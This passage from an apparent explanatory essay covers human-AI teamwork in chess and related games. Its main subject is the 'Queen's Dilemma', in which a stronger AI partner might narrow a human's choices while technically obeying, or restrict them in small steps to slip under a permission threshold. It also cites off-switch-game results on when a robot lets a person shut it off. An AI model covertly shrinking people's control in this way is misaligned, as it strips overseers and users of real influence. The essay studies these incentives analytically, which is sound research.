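A small program then learned to spot these tokens from signs such as the small model's uncertainty. With the large model writing 12.9% of the tokens, accuracy was 4.6 times that of the small model alone. The large model's share was still more than twice the 4.9%, possibly because the program had to predict which tokens matter.

### A few bad moves in strong play

In many mixed teams, the partner who moves rarely is also the weaker one. Tom Murphy's "Elo World" includes an extreme example. The paper appeared in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2019* (2019), a collection of papers from a humorous conference, but the tournament was real and took tens of thousands of hours of computing.

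Murphy wanted players of every strength between Stockfish and a program that picks legal moves at random, so he mixed the two. Before each move, a random number determined whether the mixed player would make a random legal move or use Stockfish, which could examine a million positions. The mixed players then played each other and dozens of other programs, with more than 400 games between every pair.

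| Share of moves chosen at random | Rating within the tournament |
|---|---|
| None | 2644 |
| 1/64 | 2426 |
| 1/16 | 2020 |
| 1/4 | 1278 |
| 1/2 | 976 |
| 63/64 | 463 |
| All | 439 |

Replacing one Stockfish move in 64 with a random move lowered playing strength by 218 points, while replacing one random move in 64 with a Stockfish move raised it by 24. With one random move in 64, slightly more than half of 40-move games would contain no random moves, so the loss comes from single bad moves in the other games.

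The asymmetry exists because a strong opponent needs only one blunder to win, while a good move achieves little if the next few moves lose the advantage it gained. A few interventions were so valuable in Keren's games partly because his 1500-rated player, unlike a random mover, could usually keep a good part of an advantage.

Murphy warns that the ratings often shifted noticeably as he added players, so the exact differences apply only to his tournament. The ratings are also unrelated to human ratings. The table overstates the harm an ordinary weak partner would do, because a random legal move may give away the queen and is much worse than a typical mistake by a club player. The random moves also came at random times. A weak partner would presumably do less harm by stepping in only in quiet positions, and more by taking over at critical moments.

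### Partners who want different results

In the experiments so far, both partners wanted to win. If they want opposite results, each can use its turns to undo the other's work, and having a small share of the moves is a more serious handicap.

Mathematicians study this with random-turn games, in which chance decides who moves next. In *Random-Turn Hex and Other Selection Games*, Peres, Schramm and colleagues analyse games in which two players claim cells on a board until none are left, and the result depends on who holds which cells. They prove that if a player gets each turn with probability $p$ and both sides play optimally, that player's chance of winning is the same as if each cell independently went to that player with probability $p$.

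The proof relies on copying the opponent's strategy. If both players follow the same strategy, they always want the same cell next, and chance decides who gets it, so each cell goes to the first player with probability $p$, whatever the strategy. By copying the opponent's best strategy, the first player can therefore guarantee at least this result. The opponent can copy too, so the first player can't guarantee more.

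Take a game in which whoever holds most of the cells wins, and a player who moves with probability 1/6. With three cells the player needs two or three of them, and the chance of that is

$$3\left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^2\left(\frac{5}{6}\right) + \left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^3 = \frac{16}{216} \approx 7.4\%$$

With one cell the chance would be 16.7%, with five it is 3.5%, and with nine it is 0.9%. The player would have to get lucky on more than half the turns, which becomes less likely as the number of turns grows. Skill can't help, because every cell counts equally.

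If one cell outweighs all the others together, the player wins with probability 1/6 on a board of any size, because only the first turn matters. Peres and colleagues describe two captains picking baseball teams when only two available players can pitch and a team without a pitcher always loses. If the captains alternated, each could safely leave the pitchers until later, but when a coin decides who picks, both must try to take the pitchers immediately. More generally, in win-or-lose games where extra cells never hurt, the best move is the cell most likely to decide the result if the rest were assigned at random.

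In random-turn Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and a coin toss decides who makes each move. On a large enough board, a player who wins each toss with a probability only slightly above one half can win almost every game. But when the coin is fair, Peres and colleagues give reasons to expect that the player who happened to win more tosses in a particular game has hardly any advantage on very large boards, provided games last about as long as their simulations suggest. If so, which turns a player gets matters more than having slightly more of them.

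The contrast with partners who share an aim takes two lines of algebra. Let $V(s)$ be the value of a position $s$ to the partner who moves with probability $p$, and $s'$ any position reachable in one move. If the other partner wants the opposite result,

$$V(s) = p\,\max_{s'} V(s') + (1-p)\,\min_{s'} V(s')$$

If both want the same result and choose equally well, the minimum becomes a maximum:

$$V(s) = p\,\max_{s'} V(s') + (1-p)\,\max_{s'} V(s') = \max_{s'} V(s')$$

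The probability $p$ drops out of the equation. Two such partners who both want the majority of the cells will get all of them, whether one makes a sixth of the moves or five sixths. The equation also assumes that both partners see the same best continuation, because in practice equally strong partners can still spoil each other's plans, for example when they alternate at random.

### The value of the next turn

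The value of moving next varies greatly between chess positions. Larsson and Wästlund (2017), in *Endgames in bidding chess*, calculated it for a version of chess in which a player wins by capturing the king. One of their positions, in which a white rook attacks the black king, would be checkmate in ordinary chess. If a fair coin decides who moves next, White has an even chance of capturing the king immediately. If Black gets the turn, the black king steps next to the white king, and whoever wins the next toss captures the other's king. White's chance of winning is therefore 3/4, the average of 1 and 1/2.

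If White moved with probability only 1/6, the same reasoning would give White a winning chance of 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/6, or about 31%. That is nearly twice White's share of the turns, because Black can win only by getting two turns in a row.

In another position, the white rook can attack the black king from the side whenever White gets a turn. Black's best plan is to move its king six squares towards the white king, which fails if White ever gets two turns in a row. Each step succeeds with probability 3/4, and a final toss decides which king is captured. Black's chance of winning is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}(3/4)^6$, or about 9%.

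*Bidding Chess* (Bhat and Payne, 2009) describes a version of chess in which players bid for the right to move. Each player starts with 100 chips. Before every move, both write down a bid, and the higher bidder pays that amount to the opponent and moves. In the paper's sample game, Bob has more pieces, but Alice has built up 160 of the 200 chips, enough to buy two moves in a row and capture his king.

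David Richman discovered in the 1980s that such games are closely related to random-turn games with a fair coin. If players can bid any amount, the share of the money a player needs in order to win equals 1 minus that player's chance of winning the random-turn game. In the first rook position, White needs just over a quarter of the money. *Infinite-Duration Bidding Games* (2017) uses this connection to study how hard it is to calculate these shares.

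A player's best bid is half the difference between the share of the money they need after the opponent's best move and the share they need after their own. In the rook position, White needs half the money if Black moves next and none if White does, so the best bid is a quarter of all the money. When it hardly matters who moves, the best bid is close to zero.

Keren's threshold rule also measures what is at stake in the next move, but in his experiment nobody competed for the turn. In a bidding game, the opponent values the same turns just as highly. Larsson and Wästlund show that when only the two kings are left on the board, any lead in money wins. A player with less money can't make up for it by waiting for the critical moments, because a well-informed opponent will outbid them then.

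Partners' aims often conflict only in part. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, give the example of a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. A separate program represents each waiting cat, and the programs bid for control of the robot for a fixed number of steps. What program $i$ gains by winning the auction is

$$G_i(s) = V_i^{\text{win}}(s) - V_i^{\text{lose}}(s)$$

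where $V_i^{\text{win}}$ is its expected result if it controls the robot next and $V_i^{\text{lose}}$ its result under the least favourable rival. If one cat is to the left of a junction and another is to the right, losing the auction can be costly. If all the cats are in one corner, every program wants the robot to go there and $G_i$ is small, much as move share stops mattering for partners with the same aim.

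Programs might always bid high to keep control, so the designers penalize them in proportion to their bids. They prove that when the penalty applies only to the winner, and one program has clearly more to gain than the rest, that program wins the auction in any equilibrium where bids aren't random. In tests on two Atari games and a version of the cat shelter, the bidding programs did substantially better than a single program trained to pursue all the goals.

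The penalty gives the turn to whichever program needs it most, so a program that needs it less could wait a long time. *Auction-Based Scheduling* (2023) addresses this by giving each of two programs a limited budget to bid for turns. The winner of each auction pays its bid to the loser, so the budget of a program that keeps losing grows until it can afford a turn.

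## What a faster partner does about a slower partner's mistakes

When two partners have the same aim, how they divide the turns matters only if one makes more mistakes than the other. The stronger partner can then raise the team's expected score by steering towards positions where the weaker partner's mistakes do little harm. These positions often leave the weaker partner less to decide, so an AI could narrow a person's choices while doing exactly what the person asked. Simple arithmetic shows when this would raise the expected score, but nobody appears to have tested whether AI systems do it to their own partners.

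### The Queen's Dilemma

The mathematician Daniel Murfet turned the idea into a thought experiment, the Queen's Dilemma, in November 2024. An AI plays White, and a person and a second AI play Black. The person moves when they roll a six on a die, and otherwise their AI partner moves. The person may only move the queen or pass, while their partner may move any piece, including the queen.

The die represents the difference in speed, since a faster system gets more turns. The person gets one turn in six on average, or six or seven in a 40-move game. The queen is the strongest piece, so those few turns can do a lot of good or harm.

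Murfet assumes that the person wants to win and tells the AI to put winning above everything else. He also assumes that the AI plays better than the person and can predict the person's mistakes. He expects AIs to be able to do this because learning systems find patterns, and once they surpass people, human incompetence relative to them will be one of the most prominent patterns in their data.

If all that is true, the AI should account for the person's possible mistakes when it compares positions. This step is sound, because any player who knows that a partner may blunder next turn has to rate positions lower if a blunder there would do serious damage. Murfet then suggests that the AI might arrange its pieces so that the queen has few moves. Whether it should depends on how much the team gives up by restricting the queen, which he doesn't work out. He also says the tension grows as the gap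 in skill widens, and the calculation below supports this.

Throughout, the person keeps the right to make any legal queen move on a six. Murfet worries that the person may keep control *de jure* but lose it *de facto*, still deciding on the same turns but with less influence on the outcome. He adds that people might accept a queen that gets stuck in the normal course of a game, but would object to a partner who arranged it.

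His broadest claims are about AI in general. He suggests that even perfectly aligned systems, which pursue human goals, might come to restrict human agency, and that any balance between capability and control may be temporary. He supports these claims with analogies, such as the sociologist Max Weber's picture of bureaucracy as an "iron cage", but doesn't derive them from the game.

The rules also leave unclear whether passing hands the turn to the AI or forfeits it, which affects the argument. If the AI gets the turn, trapping the queen gives it every move. If the turn is forfeited, a team with a trapped queen loses about one move in six, a serious disadvantage against an opponent that never misses one. The option to pass also protects the team, because a person who passes whenever unsure makes fewer blunders and gives the AI less reason to restrict them.

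### When restriction pays

Let $V(s)$ be the value to the team of a position $s$ in which it is about to move. Leaving out the opponent's replies, a team whose weaker member moves with probability $p$ has

$$V(s) = p\,\mathbb{E}_{m \sim h}\left[V(s_m)\right] + (1-p)\,\max_{s'} V(s')$$

Here $h$ gives the probability that the person chooses each move $m$, and $s_m$ is the position after that move. The AI picks the best continuation, but the person picks a good one only some of the time. The first term falls further below the second as the person becomes less reliable.

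An invented example makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose the AI can steer the game into an open position or a restricted one. In the open position, the team's expected score is 0.90 if its next move is right and 0.30 if it is wrong. In the restricted position, it is 0.85 whoever moves. The AI always moves correctly, and the person does so with probability $q$. The chance of a mistake is $p(1-q)$ and a mistake costs 0.60, so the open position is worth $0.90 - 0.60\,p(1-q)$. Restriction pays when

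$$p(1-q) \times 0.60 > 0.05$$

The left side is the expected damage from a mistake, and the right side is the loss from preventing it. The AI does better to restrict when $q$ is below 1/2 if the person moves with probability 1/6, and when $q$ is below 5/6 if the person moves half the time.

| Chance that the person chooses correctly | Open position, person moves 1/6 of the time | Open position, person moves 1/2 of the time |
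|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The restricted position is always worth 0.85. A person who is right 70% of the time therefore keeps an open position at dice odds, but loses it when they move half the time.

The loss from a restriction matters as much as the person's skill. With $p = 1/6$, the expected damage can't exceed 0.10 even if the person is always wrong. A restriction that lost more than that would never be worthwhile on a single turn, and the AI would leave the queen free however badly the person played.

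The AI could also reduce the damage without restricting the person. It could look for positions in which the right move is easy to find, which raises $q$ and leaves the person a decision that affects the result. Or it could look for positions with several equally good queen moves, where the person's choice would hardly affect the score but would still let them decide what kind of game to play.

The example also assumes that the person never sees anything the AI misses. If they sometimes do, restriction blocks those moves too, which makes it more harmful to the team.

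### One turn or many

On a single turn, the inequality implies that an AI has less reason to restrict a person who moves less often, because halving $p$ halves the expected damage.

But a restriction usually lasts longer than one turn. If the AI shuts the queen in behind its own pawns, the queen may stay there for much of the game. Over ten turns, the chance that the person gets at least one move is

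$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10} \approx 0.84$$

The person who is right 70% of the time and moves only on a roll of six has a 5% chance (1/6 × 0.3) of making a mistake on any one turn, so the open position is better for a single turn. Over ten turns, the chance of at least one mistake is about 40%. If any mistake drops the team to 0.30, the open position is worth only 0.66, far less than the alternative's 0.85. The person would have to be right about 95% of the time before the AI had reason to leave the position open.

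That calculation rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that all ten turns are equally critical, whereas Keren's experiments with randomly timed moves suggest that it often matters little who moves. If only one of the ten turns were critical, the single-turn result would apply again. The second is that the loss from restriction occurs only once. Pieces that hem in a queen can't be used elsewhere, so some of the loss probably recurs, and at 0.05 a turn, restriction would do more harm than good over ten turns.

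White would interfere as well, because it gains from the person's mistakes and so has a reason to open the position again. Engines can learn to exploit this kind of weakness. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built three engines for mixed teams, and all three induced extra errors from the weaker member of the opposing team.

Murfet similarly claims that human interventions meant to preserve control over an AI tend to strengthen the pressure against that control. The inequality supports part of this claim. If a supervisor who makes mistakes steps in twice as often, the expected damage doubles, so the system has more to gain by making those interventions harmless. Better interventions have the opposite effect, so Murfet's claim is too general if it covers them.

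### Threats and their limits

A reader who commented on the thought experiment pointed out that the person can bargain if the AI cares only about winning, while the person wants both to win and to play. The person can threaten not to make the best moves they see unless the AI gives them enough control. The AI must then negotiate or remove the person's control by leaving the queen no bad moves or no moves at all.

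With the invented numbers, such a threat could work only while the AI is still closing the position. Once the position is restricted, the team scores 0.85 whatever the person does, so the threat has no effect. Suppose closing it takes three turns, during which a wrong move still drops the team's score to 0.30, and the AI is planning ten turns ahead with the partner who is right 70% of the time. The person then has a 42% chance of rolling at least one six before the queen is shut in.

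| What the AI does | Person always tries to play well | Person plays badly if the AI starts to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the position open | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Restricts over three turns | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Without the threat, restriction is better by 0.11. With it, the AI does better to leave the queen alone.

Carrying out the threat also hurts the person, so somebody who cared only about winning wouldn't do it, and an AI that predicted this could ignore the threat. The threat is credible if the person would rather lose some games than have no say in them, or if they expect to play many more games with the same partner and want to show that they mean it. The threat also works only if the person notices the restriction before it is complete, which is hard for the weaker player.

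In discussing bargaining, the commenter also said that removing the queen's options weakens Black, which would in effect play without its queen against an opponent that still had one. The AI might therefore prefer to let the person play sometimes.

This is right about a queen that stays shut in all game, but the AI has methods that sacrifice less. It could exchange queens, which removes equal material from both sides and leaves the person with no piece to move. White would have reason to avoid the exchange, since it would lose the chance of a human blunder. The AI could also leave the queen free and undo the person's moves. After each human move, the AI has a five in six chance of making Black's next move, and the rules let it put the queen straight back. That wastes time and doesn't help when White can punish a blunder at once, but in slower positions the person could make any legal move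 without changing much.

### Dice or a fixed schedule

The same commenter doubted that the game needed dice. If the person moved on every sixth turn instead, they would make the same share of moves and the game would stay deterministic. With dice, every player has to average over the possible rolls, and an unexpected six can spoil a careful exchange of pieces. Murfet replied that he had meant the game as a metaphor, not a toy model. He thought some randomness in when people intervene was worth keeping, but accepted that chess might be the wrong choice for isolating the effect mathematically.

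As the commenter says, a schedule represents the difference in speed as well as dice do, but it leads to a different prediction about restriction. With a schedule, such as a manager's review of the accounts every Friday, the AI knows when the person will move. If that is turn six, it can play freely for five turns, as long as it makes the position safe before the person moves. On the person's turn $p$ is 1, so in the example the AI would restrict anyone who is right less than 11/12 of the time. With dice, the AI has to be ready for the person on every turn, as staff do for an inspector who arrives unannounced. This favours a restriction that stays in place.

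### Choice as part of the aim

The commenter's main objection was that the dilemma leaves out part of what the person wants. If "winning" stands for all the person's goals, it has to include the wish to play. A truly aligned AI would then give up some winning chances to leave the person some control. Or, if "winning" already included the wish to play, the person would have no reason to object to anything the AI did to win.

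Adding that wish to the inequality takes one more term. Let $\lambda$ be the amount of expected score that the person would give up to keep their choice. Restriction then pays only when

$$p(1-q) \times 0.60 > 0.05 + \lambda$$

At dice odds, the left side is never more than 0.10, so the faster partner should never restrict someone over a single turn if that person would give up just 0.05 to keep the choice, however badly they play. Over the ten critical turns in the earlier example, the person who is right 70% of the time would have to value the choice at about 0.19 to avoid restriction.

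Murfet accepted that one could probably measure a person's sense of agency and tell the machine how much score to trade for it. The machine would then give him the leeway that "lets me screw up the game just right for my preferences". He saw no fundamental problem with this but, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, he wasn't convinced that agency can be treated as part of winning. He was more interested in how the pattern of human inferiority would spread through the whole system.

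Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, had already argued that preserving human agency should be a separate, primary objective rather than left to ordinary alignment, because an AI can change what people intend. In their simulations, AI agents drastically shifted human values even when the agents' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. If that happened in the chess game, the AI could satisfy the inequality by reducing $\lambda$, so that the person stopped minding having little to decide. An AI that respected the person's wishes at every moment would still end up restricting that person. The simulations are simple, so they show that this can happen in principle but not how likely it is with real people.

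To reward an AI for preserving choice, its designers need a way to measure choice. Counting legal moves won't do, because an AI that always undoes the person's moves leaves the count unchanged. Researchers often use empowerment instead, which measures how much a person's actions affect what happens later. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define the version they use as

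$$E = I(A;\,S_H)$$

the mutual information between the person's actions $A$ over the next $H$ steps and the state $S_H$ at the end of them. Suppose the person is equally likely to make any of four queen moves. If each leads to a different position a few turns later, empowerment is 2 bits, enough to distinguish four cases. If the AI's replies lead to the same position every time, it is 0 bits, although the queen still had four legal moves.

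*AvE* (2020) describes an assistant rewarded for increasing a person's ability to affect their surroundings, so it didn't have to guess the person's goal. The researchers tested the method with real users. The assistant couldn't outperform one that knew the goal, but it was useful when the goal was hard to infer.

Empowerment counts bad influence as well as good. A queen move that loses the game affects the future as much as one that wins it, so an assistant that maximised empowerment might preserve the person's chances to blunder. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes this kind of conflict as perhaps the method's main risk, because reaching a goal sometimes means giving up the ability to pursue others. In chess, exchanging queens in a winning endgame leaves the person with fewer options but may be the easiest way to win. A designer would therefore have to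 weigh empowerment against the score, which again requires an estimate of $\lambda$.

### Asking first

Another reader suggested that restricting human agency could be acceptable or even beneficial. Murfet asked in reply whether it would still be acceptable if people had little control over where the restriction applied and how far it went. Requiring the AI to ask permission would give them that control.

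*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models when an AI has reason to ask a person before acting. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The paper shows that the robot gains by letting the person decide if it is uncertain about what they want and they are somewhat rational.

The same reasoning applies to the queen. Suppose restriction would raise the team's expected score by 0.10, and the AI thinks the person is equally likely to value the choice at 0.02 or at 0.30. Restricting without asking takes away a choice worth 0.16 to the person on average, for a net loss of 0.06. Never restricting gives a net result of 0. If the AI asks and the person answers correctly, they agree only when they value the choice at 0.02. Asking therefore gains 0.08 half the time, or 0.04 on average, which is better than either alternative.

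Asking loses its advantage when the person's answers are unreliable. In this example, if they answer wrongly more than about 29% of the time, the AI does better to leave the queen free without asking. If the AI is certain that the person values the choice at only 0.02, asking can't improve on restricting them, and does worse if they sometimes refuse by mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reports a similar finding by the AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person to be irrational.

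Asking for permission is awkward in the Queen's Dilemma, where the AI has orders to put winning first and knows that its partner is error-prone. The partner's answer could be another mistake, so an AI that asked only when asking improved its chances of winning would rarely ask. A permission requirement protects the person if the AI must follow it regardless of the answer it expects.

Such a rule has a drawback. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that infers their underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. But the paper also studies how performance degrades when the robot has the wrong model of what people care about or how rational they are, and it suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience. Murfet gave a similar reason for caution when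 he was asked whether people should keep control once AI fully shares their values. He answered that it is probably impossible to know when that point has come.

The rule would also need a threshold. Almost every chess move changes what the queen can do, so an AI that asked each time would have to wait for its partner on almost every turn, and the team would lose the benefit of the AI's speed. The AI could ask only about restrictions that were large or hard to reverse, but somebody would have to define "large" and "hard to reverse", and an AI trained to win would have an incentive to restrict the queen in small steps that each stayed below the threshold.

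### Experiments that come close

Nobody appears to have played the Queen's Dilemma as an experiment, with engines or people. The closest studies each test part of the argument.

Yang and colleagues looked for lost influence in small simulated worlds. A trained assistant moved boxes around a grid to increase one simulated user's empowerment, while a simulated bystander acted independently in the same space. Moving a box to clear one path could block another. Depending on the conditions, in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds the assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a reference assistant would have, such as one that acted at random.

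They also prove a result with the same structure as the restriction inequality. Call an action a trade-off if it helps the user and costs the bystander at least $\delta$. If the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant by a total of at least $\eta$, and the bystander gains no more than $\epsilon$ from everything else, the bystander must lose influence overall when

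$$\eta\,\delta > \epsilon$$

With an excess of 10 trade-off actions that each lose 0.2, the losses total at least 2, so gains of 1.5 elsewhere can't offset them.

This is good evidence that an assistant can take away someone's influence without aiming to. But the person who lost influence was a bystander whose mistakes played no part, and the assistant's objective was to give the user more influence. How often this happened also varied dramatically with the assistant's objective, even in identical layouts, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. That counts against any general rule that the better partner must displace the worse one.

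Hamade and colleagues came closer in chess, although they used no human players. In one of their games, a strong engine names the type of piece to move and a weak engine chooses the move, so the rules narrow the weak engine's options. Of the three engines adapted to a weaker partner, only one led its partner to better moves than the partner would have chosen freely, by about 0.3 percentage points of winning chances per move. The engine with the best results made its partner's moves slightly worse. A partner with fewer options can still choose badly among the moves that remain.

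With people, narrowing has worked better. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 participants played 16,000 rounds of a game about a forest fire. On each turn, the player chose one burning tile to put out from those whose AI-assigned scores were close enough to the best. A setting controlled how close the score had to be, from 0, which allowed almost nothing but the top-scoring tile, to 1, which allowed any burning tile.

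The best setting was about 0.1. Measured by the number of tiles that caught fire, players did 29.65% better with it than without help, and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The second gain is small, and the researchers picked the best of many settings from the same data, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Still, the best setting left players some choice, apparently because they noticed things the AI's scores missed. An AI designed only to get the best result should therefore have done the same.

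This study supports the first half of Murfet's argument, that restricting an error-prone person can improve results. It doesn't test whether an AI would start restricting a person without being asked, because the designers built the restriction in and players could see it on the screen. The person also made every move, so the study can't show what happens when the AI moves more often.

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people value having a part to play. In the study, 287 people caught moving targets with different AI partners. One partner ignored what the person was doing and maximised its own points, often taking targets the person was already chasing. People chose it over another partner in only 20% to 23% of pairings. They tended to prefer partners whose scores were closer to their own, but neither the person's score nor the AI's score alone predicted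 their preference.

That partner also added very little to the team's score. A considerate version, which left alone any target the person was heading for, scored nearly the same when targets were scarce and slightly higher when they were plentiful. In a task like this, giving the person room barely affects the score, so even a small $\lambda$ should be enough to favor it. However, the participants received a flat payment, so they had less reason to care about points than a chess player has to care about winning. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found a similar pattern in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where the final score only weakly predicted how much people liked their AI partner.

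More direct evidence may come from research on real-time teamwork. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) trains AI teammates with artificial partners that have human-like limits on what they can take in, to prepare the AI teammates for unfamiliar people. The results so far come from tests with other artificial partners, and the study with people isn't finished. An AI trained this way could learn either to support a limited partner or to work around one, and its score alone wouldn't be enough to tell which.

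A first test of the Queen's Dilemma could use chess engines instead of people. A strong engine would play Black with a weak engine that moves the queen when a die lands on six. In half the games, the strong engine would account for its partner's real error rate, and in the other half it would assume that its partner plays as well as it does. Because queens also get stuck in ordinary games, the test should compare how many reasonable moves the queen has on the weak engine's turns in each half. If Murfet is right, the queen should have fewer when the strong engine accounts for its partner's mistakes, and the difference should grow as the partner gets weaker.

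## Engines that choose moves a weaker partner can follow

A strong engine can help a weaker partner without restricting them, by choosing moves whose follow-up the partner is likely to find. Hamade and colleagues built engines to do this. Teams led by these engines beat teams led by a conventional engine, although the conventional engine was stronger alone.

### A good move with a hard follow-up

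Suppose an engine can either sacrifice a knight or make a quiet move. After the sacrifice, the team's expected score is 0.95 if its next move is right and 0.15 if it is wrong, because the team has then lost a knight without compensation. After the quiet move, the expected score is 0.75 if the next move is right and 0.65 if it is wrong. The engine would always find the right next move. Its partner would find it 30% of the time after the sacrifice and 80% of the time after the quiet move.

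If the partner is certain to move next, the sacrifice is worth 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.39 and the quiet move is worth 0.73. If the partner moves next with probability $p$, the sacrifice is worth $0.95 - 0.56p$ and the quiet move is worth $0.75 - 0.02p$.

| Chance that the partner moves next | Sacrifice | Quiet move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 1/6 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
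| 5/6 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

A conventional engine would sacrifice the knight in every row, because its search treats all of the team's moves as its own. The sacrifice is correct until the partner's chance of moving next passes about 37%, so it is right with the dice odds of the Queen's Dilemma but wrong with a fair coin. To choose well, the engine must account for both how often its partner moves and how strong they are.

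The first row also shows why an engine adapted to a weak partner should do worse alone. If it still plays the quiet move without a partner, it gives up 0.20.

### Several hard moves in a row

A plan that needs several accurate moves is harder still, because the chance of completing it is the product of the chances of finding each one. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models the chance that a player finds the best move as

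$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), between the engine's evaluations of the best and second-best moves. $\Delta_0$ is roughly the smallest gap the player can notice. Barthelemy sets $\Delta_0$ at 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts.

Take a plan of four moves, each half a pawn better than its closest alternative, and an engine that never errs. The formula gives these chances of completing it:

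| Partner | Finds one move | Completes the plan alone | Team completes it, partner moves 1/2 of the time | Team completes it, partner moves 1/6 of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Expert | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Barthelemy applied the formula to the engine's preferred lines in about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. Each line was eight half-moves long, and the player had to find the opponent's best replies too. At the beginner setting, the average difficulty was between 6 and 7 bits. The player would reproduce a 6-bit line about once in 64 attempts. Barthelemy concludes that engine evaluations are often of little practical use to ordinary players, who can't play the moves that justify them.

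These are calculations about imaginary beginners placed in the games of elite players, and no actual beginner took part. The measure also counts every departure from the best line as a failure, even a harmless one. For a team, what matters is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost. In Barthelemy's model the average loss on one move is

$$\Delta(1-p_1) = \frac{\Delta}{1 + e^{\Delta/\Delta_0}}$$

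A beginner loses an average of about 5 centipawns when the gap between the two best moves is 10, 28 when it is 128, and 3 when it is 500. Small gaps are hard to see but matter little, and beginners rarely miss large ones. The average loss is greatest in between, when the best move is a little more than a pawn better than the next. An engine paired with a beginner should avoid leaving them many such positions. The model considers only the two best moves, so it doesn't account for beginners who overlook both and lose a rook.

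### A coin toss before every move

Hamade and colleagues tested their engines in two team games. In the first, called stochastic tag team, a strong and a weak engine play one side together. A fair coin flip determines which of them makes each move, and they can't consult.

The conventional strong engine was Leela, an open-source descendant of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The weak partner was usually a version of Maia, a neural network trained to predict human moves, including mistakes. A team of a compatible engine and a weak partner played against a team of Leela and a weak partner, so the matches compared the strong members.

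The researchers built their compatible engines in three ways:

- **Tree** changes the search to allow for turns on which the weak partner moves, and uses Maia to estimate which moves that partner would make.
- **Expector** looks only a short way ahead. For each of its options it averages the team's winning chances over the moves the other players are likely to make, then picks the option with the highest average. In the example above it would get 0.67 for the sacrifice and 0.74 for the quiet move.
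- **Attuned** learns from experience. Its network trained on games in the team format with a weak partner, so it came to prefer moves that tended to work out well in that company.

The first two methods need an explicit model of the partner, which a designer could replace when the partner changes. Attuned stores what it has learned about its partner in its own network, so a very different partner would probably require new training. Because Expector looks only a short way ahead, it could choose a quiet move that is easy to follow up but leads, five moves later, to a position that the partner plays badly.

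The compatible engines were weaker than Leela in ordinary chess, but their teams did better than Leela's. A single rating therefore can't measure both abilities, and the strongest available engine could be the wrong choice for a mixed team.

### Naming the piece

The second game, hand-and-brain chess, divides every move between the partners. The "brain" names a type of piece, and the "hand" chooses a move with a piece of that type. According to Chess.com's guide *Hand And Brain*, the stronger player usually plays the brain, who may not hint at the move they have in mind. Ciancarini and Pareschi propose classifying hybrid systems by where and when their members' abilities combine. In hand-and-brain this happens within each move, rather than across a sequence of moves as in tag team.

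A conventional engine in the brain role names the piece that makes the best move. A compatible one has to consider what the hand will do with it. If $h(m \mid t)$ is the probability that the hand chooses move $m$ after hearing piece type $t$, the brain should name the type with the highest

$$\sum_m h(m \mid t)\,V(m)$$

where $V(m)$ is the team's expected score after the move. Suppose the best move on the board is a knight fork worth 0.90, but the hand would find it only 40% of the time and otherwise make a knight move worth 0.40. Naming the knight is then worth 0.60. The best rook move is worth only 0.72, but the hand would find it half the time and otherwise play one worth 0.66, so naming the rook is worth 0.69. The conventional engine says "knight" and the compatible engine says "rook".

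Hamade and colleagues always gave the strong engine the brain role. Their compatible engines beat Leela in this game too.

### Helping the partner or tricking the opponent

Because both teams had a weak member, a compatible engine could win by helping its own partner make fewer or smaller mistakes, or by inducing the opposing team's weak member to make more. The final score can't separate these effects, so Hamade and colleagues also measured how much the weak engines' moves reduced their team's winning chances, separately for each team. In hand-and-brain, they could compare the partner's move after being told a piece type with the move it would have chosen freely in the same position.

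As noted in the previous section, all three engines induced extra errors from the opposing weak engine, and the most successful one in hand-and-brain made its own partner's moves slightly worse. Its advantage must therefore have come at least partly from the opposing side's extra errors.

That limits what we can conclude from the results about helping a person. Tricking would help much less against an opponent with no weak member, and an engine that had given up some of its own strength to trick might then be a worse partner than Leela. Most shared work outside games has no opponent. A team match against a single strong engine would be a harder test of whether an engine helps its partner, because almost all the benefit would have to come from the partner's play.

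The quality of the partner's next move is also an incomplete measure of the engine's help. An engine might leave its partner a choice between two slightly inferior moves that both lead to simple positions. The partner's next move would then look worse, but the one after it might be much better.

### People who could switch roles

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had people play hand-and-brain chess with Maia. They changed one rule so that the person chose on every turn whether to be the hand or the brain.

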